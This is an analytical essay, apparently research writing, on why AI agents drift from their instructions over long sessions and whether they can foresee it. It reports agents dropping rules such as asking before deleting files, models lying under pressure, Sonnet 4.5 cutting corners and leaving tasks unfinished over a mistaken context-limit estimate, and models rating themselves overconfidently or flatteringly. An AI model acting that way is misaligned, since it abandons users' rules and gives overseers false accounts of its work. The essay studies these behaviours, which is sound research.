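The researchers also inserted an anchor of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. It contained a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, followed by one example of a bare shell command. The anchor raised nearly every model's score close to 3. Sonnet 4.5's score stayed at 3 after 20 further exchanges without another reminder.

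But the anchor almost supplies the answer. If we tell a model that it has no preferences and then ask for its favourite language, a high score shows that it follows a recent instruction. With the anchor, Opus 4.1's score rose from 0.93 to 2.77, far above the 0.88 it had after filler, so the anchor produced a register that the model didn't have before the session.

Tests on Sonnet 5 separate the effect of the anchor's wording from the effect of the interruption itself. They compare the anchor with placebos that have the same structure but are about unrelated topics, such as converting kilometres to metres.

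| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions before and after the session, without the example | 2.99 |

Any structured interruption raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62, and the anchor's wording accounted for most of the remaining gain. But on four other output formats, the anchor helped no more than a placebo.

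The most informative comparison for dilution is between reminder positions. When the researchers put the identity reminder in the system prompt, ahead of the session, the four older Anthropic models scored between 2.50 and 2.85, which was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with no reminder. Putting the reminder at the end added only another 0.15 to 0.43. So an instruction at the start of the context kept most of its effect through about 7,500 tokens of real work. The gap between positions may overstate the effect of distance, because the reminder at the end also contained the example. We can't tell from this test whether the instruction would survive 100,000 tokens equally well.

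### Assigned characters over 100 rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied characters assigned by a system prompt over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, what its favourite book was. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made requests taken from real chats, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

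The method resembles the use of discarded copies in *ContextEcho*. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from an empty history to the full dialogue, and added test questions to each version. No dialogue exceeded 110,000 tokens, and all fit within the models' context windows.

In both kinds of dialogue, the models kept to their assigned characters less well as the conversation went on. A judge model gave lower scores over time for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character, and the decline was steeper in goal-oriented dialogues. On a personality questionnaire, the models moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the same model with no character assigned. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished answers in character from ordinary ones, and found 41% fewer after the full dialogues. Larger models drifted less from their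 characters, but the drift occurred even in the largest.

At the start, models playing a character also gave poorer answers to general requests, such as converting a number to binary, than the same models without a character. In the interviews, this difference disappeared as the character faded. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the answers first improved and then got worse. The late decline also occurred in models without a character, so fading can't explain it. A long series of unrelated tasks may itself make answers worse.

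Fading also made the models safer. At first, models with a persona were more likely than models without one to answer harmful requests, but they refused more often as the dialogue went on, moving toward the usual rate. But for a tutor built to ask questions instead of giving answers, the same return to default behaviour is a failure, even if its answers are all correct.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the description of the character. They didn't measure attention, and dilution alone doesn't explain why the kind of dialogue matters, since the difference between kinds remained when they controlled for the number of tokens. Imitation explains this difference better, because an interview fills the context with replies in character, while a request for a recipe produces text that an ordinary assistant could have written.

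However, imitation doesn't explain the drift in the interviews well. Nearly all the early replies there were in character, so a model that copied its own past replies should have stayed in character. The character still faded, but more slowly. Some other influence must have outweighed the examples. Two reasonable candidates are weaker attention to the description and a steady pull toward the default manner the model learned in training.

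That pull toward the default assistant can't fully explain drift either. Ordinary tasks did move the HAL 9000 persona closer to the default assistant, but in the coding sessions, ordinary work made the default assistant itself talk less like an assistant.

### Drift that settles at a level

Dongre and colleagues describe drift with a recurrence, a formula that gives each turn's value from the one before:

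Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Dₜ is the divergence from GPT-4.1's token probabilities at turn t, which is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical. The function g is the systematic change in divergence from one turn to the next. If g is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, it moves the divergence toward a fixed level. ηₜ is random variation of limited size, and δₜ is the reduction caused by a reminder, or 0 if there is no reminder. D* is the divergence at which the average change is zero.

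If g(D) = 4 − 0.5D and we ignore the random part, g is zero at D = 8, so the divergence levels off at 8. If the divergence starts at 2, the first change is 4 − 1 = 3, which brings it to 5. The next is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which brings it to 6.5. The table continues this calculation and adds reminders that each reduce the divergence by 3.

| Turn | No reminder | One reminder after turn 4 | A reminder every turn after turn 4 |
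|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 2.3 |

In this model, a single reminder helps for a few turns and then wears off. Only repeated reminders lower the level, here from 8 to 2.

Dongre and colleagues tested for such a level by fitting a straight line to the changes, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ, which puts the level at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the level is 20.4. In the fitted model, each turn multiplies the difference from that level by 1 + b, which is −0.43 here. Starting from 10, the values are therefore 24.9, then 18.5, then 21.2.

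For Llama-3.1-70B, b was −1.05, so almost none of one turn's deviation from the level carries over to the next. If one turn is 10 points above the level, the next is expected to be half a point below it. Independent random values around a constant average would give a b of −1, so this fit shows no sign of a restoring force. Each session also provides at most seven changes.

The fitted lines are also weak evidence about reminders. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44, which means each deviation from the estimated level would change sign and grow by 44% per turn, so the model would never settle at that level. For the 70B model, reminders raised the estimated level from 14.8 to 15.7.

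The theory has a similar gap. It limits the distance from the level to

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest random variation and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Dongre and colleagues conclude that reminders lower the level once δ̄ exceeds ε. But the right side then eventually becomes negative, which no distance can be, so the formula can't hold in the case that matters. They present it as an aid to interpretation, and the recurrence doesn't depend on it.

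The simulated shopping and airline conversations give better evidence that reminders work. With reminders at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in the three models tested, and a judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases divergence rose again after the reminders, as the recurrence predicts when reminders are occasional.

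### Early onset, levelling off and quick recovery

The register drift in *ContextEcho* began too early for compaction to be its source. Three of the four Anthropic models had drifted by step 25, and the first compaction came at step 1,338.

How early the drift began also limits what self-conditioning can explain. The context at step 1 held only the session's first message, so Sonnet 4.5 had no earlier replies to copy. Its drift at step 1 more likely came from that message, which established that this was a working session. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 drifted only after a few more messages, which fits imitation better. A handful of contrary turns was also enough to make several models abandon an instruction in Camassa and Shiller's experiment.

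The timing is weak evidence against dilution, because under uniform attention a system prompt loses most of its attention share early in a session. Dilution would therefore also produce an early drop followed by a long flat stretch. The control is better evidence against it, because filler of the same length didn't have the same effect. That filler was mock Latin, which may draw less attention than real text, as Liu's retrieval tests suggest, but the context may also contain no description of the usual register that could be diluted. An assigned character does have such a description, so dilution remains a plausible part of the reason characters fade.

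If drift comes from accumulated examples, it should level off when each new example adds less than the one before, as in the power law. Levelling off fits poorly with the simple Bayesian sum, in which compliance holds for a while and then collapses. Self-conditioning would keep drift growing if each reply departed a little further from the default than the last. The coding sessions show no such growth, and in Sonnet 5 drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly. A fixed-length window would hide some accumulation, but the uncut contexts gave the same pattern. Drift from an assigned character levels off for a simpler reason, which is that a model that has returned to its default behaviour has already lost the character.

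A reminder would produce a quick recovery under any of the proposed causes, so how long the recovery lasts is better evidence for telling them apart. In Sonnet 5, the anchor's effect was still near its maximum after 100 further agent messages, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded over the same distance. If dilution alone determined their influence, two short reminders in the same place should fade at similar rates. The anchor may have lasted because it ruled out the answers that the questions tended to elicit, whereas the goal had little to do with those questions.

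Recovery without a reminder is stronger evidence. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had two language models converse, with one playing a person seeking advice. They changed only the speaker labels in the history, so that each model saw every message marked as its own or its partner's. Compared with an ordinary labelled transcript, this reduced persona drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers no longer found one speaker echoing the other. The context was almost exactly as long as before, so dilution can't explain the improvement. Part of the drift apparently came from the models continuing in the style of the wrong earlier messages.

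A similar change to the coding sessions would help separate the remaining explanations. The shuffled and unrelated sessions all still contained an agent's replies, along with user messages and tool results. Researchers could replace only the replies with neutral ones of the same length. If the drift remained, the work itself must cause it, and if it disappeared, the model was copying the agent.

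## Which causes of drift an agent could anticipate

An operator who knows that a model drifts can schedule reminders or store the model's rules outside the compaction summary. An agent could take similar precautions if it could foresee how its own behaviour will change. How well it can foresee drift probably depends on the cause, and compaction looks the easiest to anticipate.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

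Economists and philosophers have long studied a similar problem in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. Lotito credits the economist Robert Strotz with introducing the problem, in an article usually dated 1955 or 1956. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

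Suppose someone wants to watch one episode of a series and then go to bed. They would rather watch none than two, but once the first episode ends they will want to see the second. Three kinds of planner handle this differently:

- A naive planner assumes that its later self will follow the plan. It starts the first episode and ends up watching two.
- A sophisticated planner predicts the departure and plans around it. If it has no way to stop its later self, it watches none.
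- A resolute planner keeps to the plan it adopted and watches one.

The sophisticated planner avoids the worst outcome but misses the best one. It does better if it can restrict its later self, for example by setting the television to turn off after one episode. Le Yaouanq distinguishes the types by their willingness to commit in this way. Sophisticated people choose exactly the restrictions they need, while naive people underestimate how often they will depart from their plans.

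The agent that has to ask before deleting files faces a comparable choice. If it is naive, it starts work assuming it will still ask at step 300. If it is sophisticated, it expects that it might stop asking, so it has the operator put a permission check on deletions. A resolute agent would still ask at step 300 because it adopted that rule at step 1. Resoluteness doesn't require the agent to predict drift, but it can't help once a summary has dropped the rule.

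The comparison with people is imperfect because the person in the television example changes preferences, while a drifting agent may have lost a rule or copied a mistake. A sophisticated agent could plan around any of these, but the precautions depend on the cause, so it helps to know which one is at work.

Sophistication is rare even in people. In an experiment that tested for the three types, Hey and Lotito (*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, 2007) found that most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated.

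### Five questions about each cause

To plan around drift, an agent has to know that it occurs, when it will occur and in which direction it will change the agent's behavior. It also matters whether the agent can notice drift as it happens and whether it can do anything beforehand. The table answers these questions for the four proposed causes and for shifts triggered by a user's message. A dagger (†) marks answers inferred from how the cause works, not tested directly.

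| Cause | Does it know the effect exists? | Does it know when? | Does it know the direction? | Can it notice? | Can it act beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Probably, from published research† | Roughly, from the length of the context† | Only that the instruction weakens† | Doubtful† | Yes, by scheduling reminders† |
| Self-conditioning | Probably, from published research† | Not before the first mistake† | Toward what it has already done | Rarely, since models seldom challenge errors in their own replies | Yes, by arranging outside checks† |
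| Accumulated examples | Probably, from published research† | Poorly, since the number needed varies from 1 to more than 50 | Toward the behaviour in the examples | Possibly, since it can read the examples† | Partly, by restating the rule after contrary material† |
| Compaction | Yes, if it knows what software it runs in† | Yes, if it knows the threshold and how many tokens it has used | Partly, since summaries lose rules about how to work most often | Not afterwards, unless it has a copy to compare† | Yes, by saving rules outside the context |
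| A user's message | Probably, from published research† | No, since it depends on the user† | Partly, since emotional messages and questions about the model's nature move it away from the assistant | Doubtful, since self-ratings are unreliable | Hardly, though the operator can add reminders† |

Compaction is the most predictable cause because software determines its timing. An agent that knows the threshold can estimate when the next summary will come, even if it knows nothing about its own psychology. It can also expect a rule from the user's first message to be at greater risk of being lost than one in the system prompt.

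An agent can also partly calculate dilution, but it can't tell from the calculation when its behaviour will change. Dongre and colleagues write that drift is usually expected to grow steadily because of limited memory and compounding errors. An agent that expected this would schedule its reminders for late in the session, too late for the models in *ContextEcho* that drifted almost at once.

The direction of drift is hard to predict from a general rule. Ko and Geiping discuss an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character moves toward whatever its training reinforced most. An agent relying on this argument would have predicted the wrong direction in the coding sessions, where the default assistant's manner faded.

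Self-conditioning, in which an agent copies its own earlier mistakes, is hard to anticipate for a different reason. If an agent could predict its first mistake, it would presumably avoid it and have nothing to copy. An agent can therefore prepare only for the possibility of some mistake, for instance by running tests after each change to the code. After the first mistake, the likely direction of drift is much clearer, but only if the agent recognizes the mistake.

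The timing of shifts set off by a user's message is the hardest to predict. The latest message predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well, so an agent would have to predict what the user will write in order to predict its own behaviour. At best, it can know what kind of work it has. Lu and colleagues' tests of therapy-like conversations suggest that an assistant in a counselling app has more reason to expect drift than one that edits spreadsheets.

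### Predicting one's own answers

An agent could learn most of the answer to the first question from papers about drift, but to predict how far it will drift itself, it needs to know how it behaves. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of self-knowledge by asking models to predict a property of their answer to a prompt without giving the answer, such as its second character or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers then ran the prompt separately and compared the answer with the prediction.

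Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether the model was using anything beyond those examples, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same kind of data. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's answers, reached only 31.8%. More data didn't close the gap. Llama also predicted GPT-4o's answers less accurately than GPT-4o did.

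In another experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions partly followed the change in behaviour, which is encouraging for an agent that has to foresee such a change.

But the behaviours that models failed to predict in the study are closer to drift than the ones they succeeded in predicting. Models couldn't beat the guessing baseline when predicting a property of a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked questions such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

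Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own answer by internally computing the answer and then identifying the property. That method could work for a one-word answer, but it is unlikely to work for behaviour at step 300, which depends on hundreds of replies and tool results that don't exist yet.

The ability may also be narrow. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that Binder and colleagues' models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. The paper tested models' reports about language, controlling for how similar two models' internal predictions were, and found no introspection.

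### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own tendencies, using tendencies closer to those involved in drift. They measured how often 12 models gave in to pushback, lied under pressure, broke an agent's policy or showed other such behaviors under many conditions. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

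| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
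| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. Its answers fit other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned from text a theory of how AI assistants behave, but have little knowledge of their own particular tendencies. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

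Naming the model made its answers more flattering to itself. For harmful behaviours, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. An agent with this bias would be a naive planner in Le Yaouanq's sense, because it underestimates how often it will depart from its plan.

An agent can still learn from a general theory of AI assistants that drift exists. The theory is much less useful when models differ as widely as they do in *ContextEcho*, since an agent that predicted the average gap would be badly wrong about the models with the smallest and largest gaps. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models differed most in two tests of agents' behaviour, so knowledge of the particular model would be most useful there. Their results on agents are less conclusive, though, because the models received only the opening of each interaction.

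No published study appears to have asked a model to forecast its own drift over a session and then checked the forecast. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could describe a planned session to a model, ask how often it will follow a rule at steps 1, 25 and 500, and measure its compliance on copies of the context that are discarded afterward. They would also need a forecast for AI agents in general and one from another model, since an accurate forecast might otherwise reflect only general knowledge about how agents behave.

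### Noticing a change under way

An agent that can't predict drift might still notice it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject a "thought", added a vector for a concept such as "dust" to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and identify the concept before writing the word.

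Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the standard production models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. When Lindsey didn't explain the setup and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness. An agent at work usually gets no hint that its state may have changed, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often it would notice drift.

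Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on self-conditioning. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he added the vector for bread to the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the reply as intended. The model therefore seems to compare a reply with its earlier activations. This comparison could detect text that someone else wrote under the model's role marker, but it would probably miss real drift, because the earlier activations would match a lapse the model produced itself.

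Later tests raise doubts about what the detection experiment measures. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the basic result, often reported these prompts as injections too. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may simply detect that something is unusual.

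*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models' reports depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but it still found some evidence of introspection after its controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

A general sense that something is unusual, whatever its source, would be enough to alert an agent to drift, but drift may not seem unusual from inside the session. An informal reply after 50 informal replies fits its context, unlike an injected concept, which stands out because nothing in the context explains it. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested gradual changes.

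*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) comes closer to measuring gradual change. The researchers ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight small models and, after each turn, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared these ratings with internal measures of the same states, based on directions in the activations that they found in much the same way as persona vectors. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the internal measures fell. For impulsivity, both rose.

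Asking the models about their emotional state also changed that state. The question moved the internal measures by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. An agent that stops to ask itself whether it has drifted may therefore get an answer about its state after the question, not before it. The interruption could still be useful, as when GPT-4o reviewed its portfolio after a question about its goal. However, the models whose internal states were measured had at most 27 billion parameters, and emotional states are very different from compliance with a rule.

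A more practical method is for the agent to read the transcript. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, because another reader could reach the same conclusion from the text. But it is enough to check a rule about deletions, since the agent could compare the number of files it deleted with the number of times it asked first. A separate model could also do this, and might do it better if it is less inclined to trust the agent's replies.

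### Forecasting failure during a task

Some researchers have had agents forecast whether they will succeed, which is easier to score than drift. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten models worked on 500 software problems and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although experience with the task should have improved their estimates. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

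*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which agents were less well calibrated after seeing a proposed solution than before the attempt. If an agent is drifting, its confidence in its own work could grow as the work gets worse.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model would fail about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. Both models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

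The same problem could make a sophisticated agent behave like a naive one. Suppose a permission check takes 5 units of effort and a wrongful deletion wastes 100. If the agent puts the chance of a wrongful deletion at 2%, the expected loss is 2 and the check doesn't seem worthwhile. If the real chance is 20%, the expected loss is 20 and the agent should have checked, even though it reasoned correctly from its forecast.

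Training can improve such forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence estimates that matched the outcome. Their calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 on text-based household tasks. The trained agents could tell from the first step which tasks they were likely to fail, but they had much more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

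Forecasting drift depends more on recognizing that the current session has begun to go wrong than on knowing that long debugging sessions are hard in general. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early signs of uncertainty can't predict failure in long research tasks, where agents often switch from one line of search to another.

### Knowing how much context remains

Some models receive the information they need to predict when their context will fill up. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 automatically receive the size of their context window in the system prompt. After each tool call, they get an update on their token usage, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left.

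Awareness of its context limit can change how a model works, sometimes for the worse. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty. *The model that learned to worry*, a blog post by fischerafael on Cognition's findings, adds that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and that its estimates were very precise despite being wrong.

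The model underestimated how far away the limit was and planned around that estimate. So a forecast can itself cause a departure from the task. Compaction didn't solve the problem. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 needed full resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a written handoff from the previous one.

More recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, do not receive the automatic updates. Operators can give them an explicit token budget instead. Without one, an agent using one of these models may know that compaction exists but have only a rough idea of when it will happen.

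Agents don't always track a token budget well, even when they are told what it is. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a stated budget of 5 million tokens before submitting their work. When the researchers let them continue past the limit, some did substantially better, so poor tracking had hurt their results. Other agents did poor work without running out of tokens.

Researchers are building this kind of forecast into tests and training. *BAGEN* (2026) tells an agent how many tokens each turn has used and asks whether it can finish within its limit. If it can, the agent must give a lower and an upper estimate of the tokens still needed. *ContextBudget* (2026) trains search agents to decide how much of their history to compress based on the space left, and rewards only runs that stay within the budget. Neither has the agent predict which rules it will stop following, but an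 agent that knows when its history will be summarized could save those rules first.

### Notes for a later self

Writing notes before compaction is the clearest case of sophisticated planning available to current agents. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets a model save information in files outside the context and use it in later sessions. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, describes a Claude agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps. The agent kept notes on its objectives, explored regions and battle tactics, and used them to continue playing after its context was reset.

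The example shows that notes can help an agent continue a task after a reset, but it doesn't show that they preserve rules. Progress in a game comes up constantly, so the agent has good reason to write it down and look it up. A ban on deleting files may never come up before the summary, and a note about it helps only if the later agent reads it. Chen's pinning method doesn't depend on the agent reading a note, because the software puts the rule back automatically.

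Deciding what to save is easier for instructions than for facts. The agent can't know which of a thousand file names it will need, but it can usually recognize an instruction that applies for the rest of the session.

Notes are also the agent's own output, so they can spread its mistakes. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents predicted real events as news about them arrived, and kept notes in memory. Some came to treat their earlier explanations and lessons as established facts, which led to overconfident errors.

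### Knowing the goal without pursuing it

An agent might accurately predict its own drift and still drift, since some of the trading agents named the right goal but bought the wrong stocks.

This is a serious problem for any precaution that needs the later agent's cooperation. A reminder works only if the later agent follows it, and a promise to ask before deleting files is no stronger than the original rule. An agent that relies on such plans is hoping that it will stick to them later, and the evidence from reversed prompts and inherited histories gives little reason to expect that every model will.

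The objection has less force against precautions that change what the later agent can do. If the agent has the operator make a folder read-only at step 1, it can't delete the files at step 300, even if it then prefers to. Sophisticated choice, which takes the later self's behaviour as given, was designed for this situation. But the agent has to act while it still follows the rule, and it needs permission to restrict itself. Many agents probably lack that permission, in which case the operator has to set up the restriction.

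### Forecasts based on older models

Another objection is that much of a model's information about drift comes from texts about earlier models. The training data of a 2026 model may include the finding that chatbots drift within eight rounds, which came from a 2023 model, but little or nothing about the 2026 model itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it would then describe AI assistants in general rather than itself.

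Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. Putting the record in a model's context instead avoids this problem. However, another model made better predictions from the same record, so the operator might as well use that one.

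Developers have the same difficulty with their own assumptions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company added context resets because Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its tasks too early, and that the assumption behind them no longer held when it used the same software with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had learned about its own habits from reports on Sonnet 4.5, it might have expected a problem it didn't have.

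Whether a forecast of drift holds for a new model depends on the cause. Compaction depends mostly on the software, so a forecast of it stays correct when a new model runs in the same software, although the new model may keep more rules in its summaries. Forecasts of persona drift are much less reliable across models, because recent models range from almost no drift to a large amount.

Whether a forecast helps also depends on what the agent does with it. Restoring a few rules after each compaction takes so little space that doing it needlessly does almost no harm. Sonnet 4.5 left work unfinished because of a wrong estimate, and this did far more harm than the problem the model was trying to avoid.
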